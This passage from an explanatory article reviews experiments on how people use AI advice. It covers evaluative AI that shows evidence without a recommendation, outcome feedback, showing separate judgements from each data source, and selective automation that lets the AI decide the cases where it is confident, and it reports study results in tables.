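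This is consistent with the 2021 result, because Cau and Spano deliberately left out cognitive forcing and showed everyone the AI's advice straight away. The trait might matter only when a design demands extra effort, or it might matter less in harder tasks, as Cau and Spano suggest. Either way, a company would learn more from its employees' record of catching mistakes than from a personality test.

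### Evidence without a recommendation

Users who must answer before seeing the AI's advice still get a recommendation, along with reasons to accept it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving the recommendation out. In this approach, called "evaluative AI", the user chooses which options to consider and the system gives evidence for and against each one.

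Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma can select it and see that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then check the evidence on melanoma the same way.

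A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons for the AI's answer and against the alternatives. Miller thinks people make better decisions when they test their own ideas. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one explanation for a problem did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

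Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for fairly important decisions that come up rarely enough that people have time to explore the options. It would suit a lender considering one large business loan better than a planner who must quickly review 3,000 forecasts.

Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested the idea on 302 members of the public. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each fact about a house supported each price band, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

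$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{price band})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{any other band})}$$

If 60% of high-priced houses are in a top-rated location but only 20% of other houses are, a top-rated location is three times as common among high-priced houses. Its weight is then log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. The weight would be zero if top-rated locations were equally common in both groups, and negative if they were rarer among high-priced houses.

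One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence on that price band. A second saw the same evidence but not the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence on all three bands without a recommendation. Two of the groups never saw the AI's answer, so the table counts how often people's answers matched it:

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three bands |
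|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Differed from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The error score counts a confident mistake more heavily than a hesitant one. People who saw the evidence on all three bands had significantly lower error scores than either of the other groups, and they took no longer. That partly answers the objection about effort, although time is only a rough measure of how hard people had to think.

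Hiding the recommendation without changing anything else reduced overreliance just as much, but people then differed from the AI on 41% of the houses it got right. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw only the evidence for a hidden answer often ignored that evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it referred to.

The AI in the main experiment was wrong on half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all three price bands led people to avoid about 21 more of every 100 wrong answers, but to miss about 7 more of every 100 right ones. If those rates stayed the same, the gain would outweigh the loss only for an AI that was right less than about 76% of the time, and many companies use more accurate models than that. The real threshold would be lower,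 because someone who avoids one wrong band can pick the other wrong one.

Evidence can also be misleading on every option at once, so leaving out the recommendation doesn't protect people from a model that is wrong about the evidence. For one house, all the evidence on a medium price was positive, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant in the second experiment chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

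For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months with a team at a Norwegian hospital building a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team's attempts to explain how the model worked didn't satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of the prediction did, because they could compare it with their own assessment.

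The clinicians always had their own assessment to compare with the prediction, since the team was allowed to show it to them only after they had decided on further treatment. This was in effect the answer-first design, and the clinicians accepted it. But the trial involved three clinicians and nine infants, and it examined whether the clinicians trusted the system, not whether it improved their diagnoses.

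### Finding out what happened

A planner who compares each forecast with the week's actual sales can learn when to trust the system. Researchers call information about actual results outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that only ten gave any participants this feedback.

Berger and colleagues compared people using AI with the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. In studies with explanations but no feedback, people using AI did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes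 how reliable the AI is.

That is plausible, but these studies can't establish it because none of them randomly assigned feedback. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks people were already good at. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, which gave feedback, people using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations.

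An earlier pair of experiments did assign both at random. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), about 1,500 people estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors most influenced the AI's estimates in general, calculated with SHAP, or its estimate for that couple, calculated with LIME. After each couple, half of all participants learned the real outcome.

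Feedback made people move about 0.3 standard deviations further towards the AI's estimate. The effect of explanations was half that size or less, and not reliable. This is how much people's average error fell once they had seen the AI's estimate:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Factors that mattered in general | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Factors that mattered for this couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

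Feedback significantly improved accuracy in the first experiment but not in the second. Explanations didn't significantly improve it in either. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should have helped more when people also got feedback. The results in the table point slightly that way, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Ten couples may have been too few for people to learn which explanations to doubt.

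Feedback worked by leading people to follow the AI more, not by making them more suspicious. The AI was better than they were on average. But after a case in which following the AI had made their answer worse, they followed it less on the next one, and their accuracy suffered. A planner might likewise drop a good forecasting system after one bad week.

People seem to learn little about when to trust an AI if they don't find out whether it was right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions without learning the diagnoses. Their trust didn't match the AI's accuracy any better as they went along.

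Some analysts get much better feedback than others. A planner sees sales figures within days, but one who orders too little learns only that the product sold out, not how much more would have sold. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An inspector could get quick feedback if the factory tested a sample of the products the inspector passed.

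### Splitting the advice by source

An AI that combines several kinds of data could also show its assessment from each kind alone. If those assessments differ, the user might look more closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones.

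The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the photographs and specifications agreed. Agreement therefore told participants nothing about whether to trust the advice, but they treated it as confirmation:

| | Combined judgement only | With separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agreed: overruled wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
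| Sources disagreed: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources disagreed: overruled wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The separate judgements were meant to alert people to conflicts, but they had no effect when the two judgements disagreed. They made people a third less likely to overrule a mistake when the judgements agreed. Both came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

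Half of the participants also saw written explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%). That took accuracy from about 62% to 65%, though people got no better at catching mistakes. Every group was still less accurate than the AI alone.

In a real system, disagreement between sources might well indicate a mistake. The researchers suggest showing the separate judgements only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict. This would avoid the false reassurance, but nobody has yet tested whether people would act on the warning.

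### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

In all these designs, a person looks at every case. With selective automation, the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues compared selective automation with other ways of dividing the work in their fact-checking experiment, in which people could search the web but GPT-4o couldn't.

They first asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements really were true. The researchers then calculated how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence:

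| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides after seeing the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when it was unsure and made things worse when it was confident. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to give the other statements to people. From these results, the researchers predicted how accurate each arrangement would be:

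| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 67.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| People, after seeing the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested all of these except full automation. The results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions, and the differences between the arrangements were as expected. Selective automation did best. People checking the statements left to them did about as well without the AI's estimate as with it, because an uncertain estimate gives them little information.

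The gain in accuracy over showing everyone the AI's estimate was under two percentage points, but people also had fewer statements to check. For a company with thousands of routine decisions, having less to check may matter more than the added accuracy. The experiment didn't include explanations, which might have helped people with the uncertain statements. Showing evidence for and against each answer, as Miller proposes, could be worth trying for those statements because people would have fewer cases to spend time on.

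The main drawback is that nobody checks the decisions the AI is confident about. If it is right on 90% of the statements it rates as 90% likely to be true, one in ten of those decisions is wrong and goes unnoticed. A good average record also doesn't help when a case has changed in a way the AI can't detect. If head office cancels a promotion without updating the system, for example, the forecast of 130 units may look as certain as any other.

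Selective automation therefore needs other ways to bring a case to someone's attention. A company could flag unusual cases for review regardless of the AI's confidence level, and tell planners which features the model uses so that they can step in when they know something relevant that those features don't cover.

As AI improves, people will have less of the ordinary work left to check. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.
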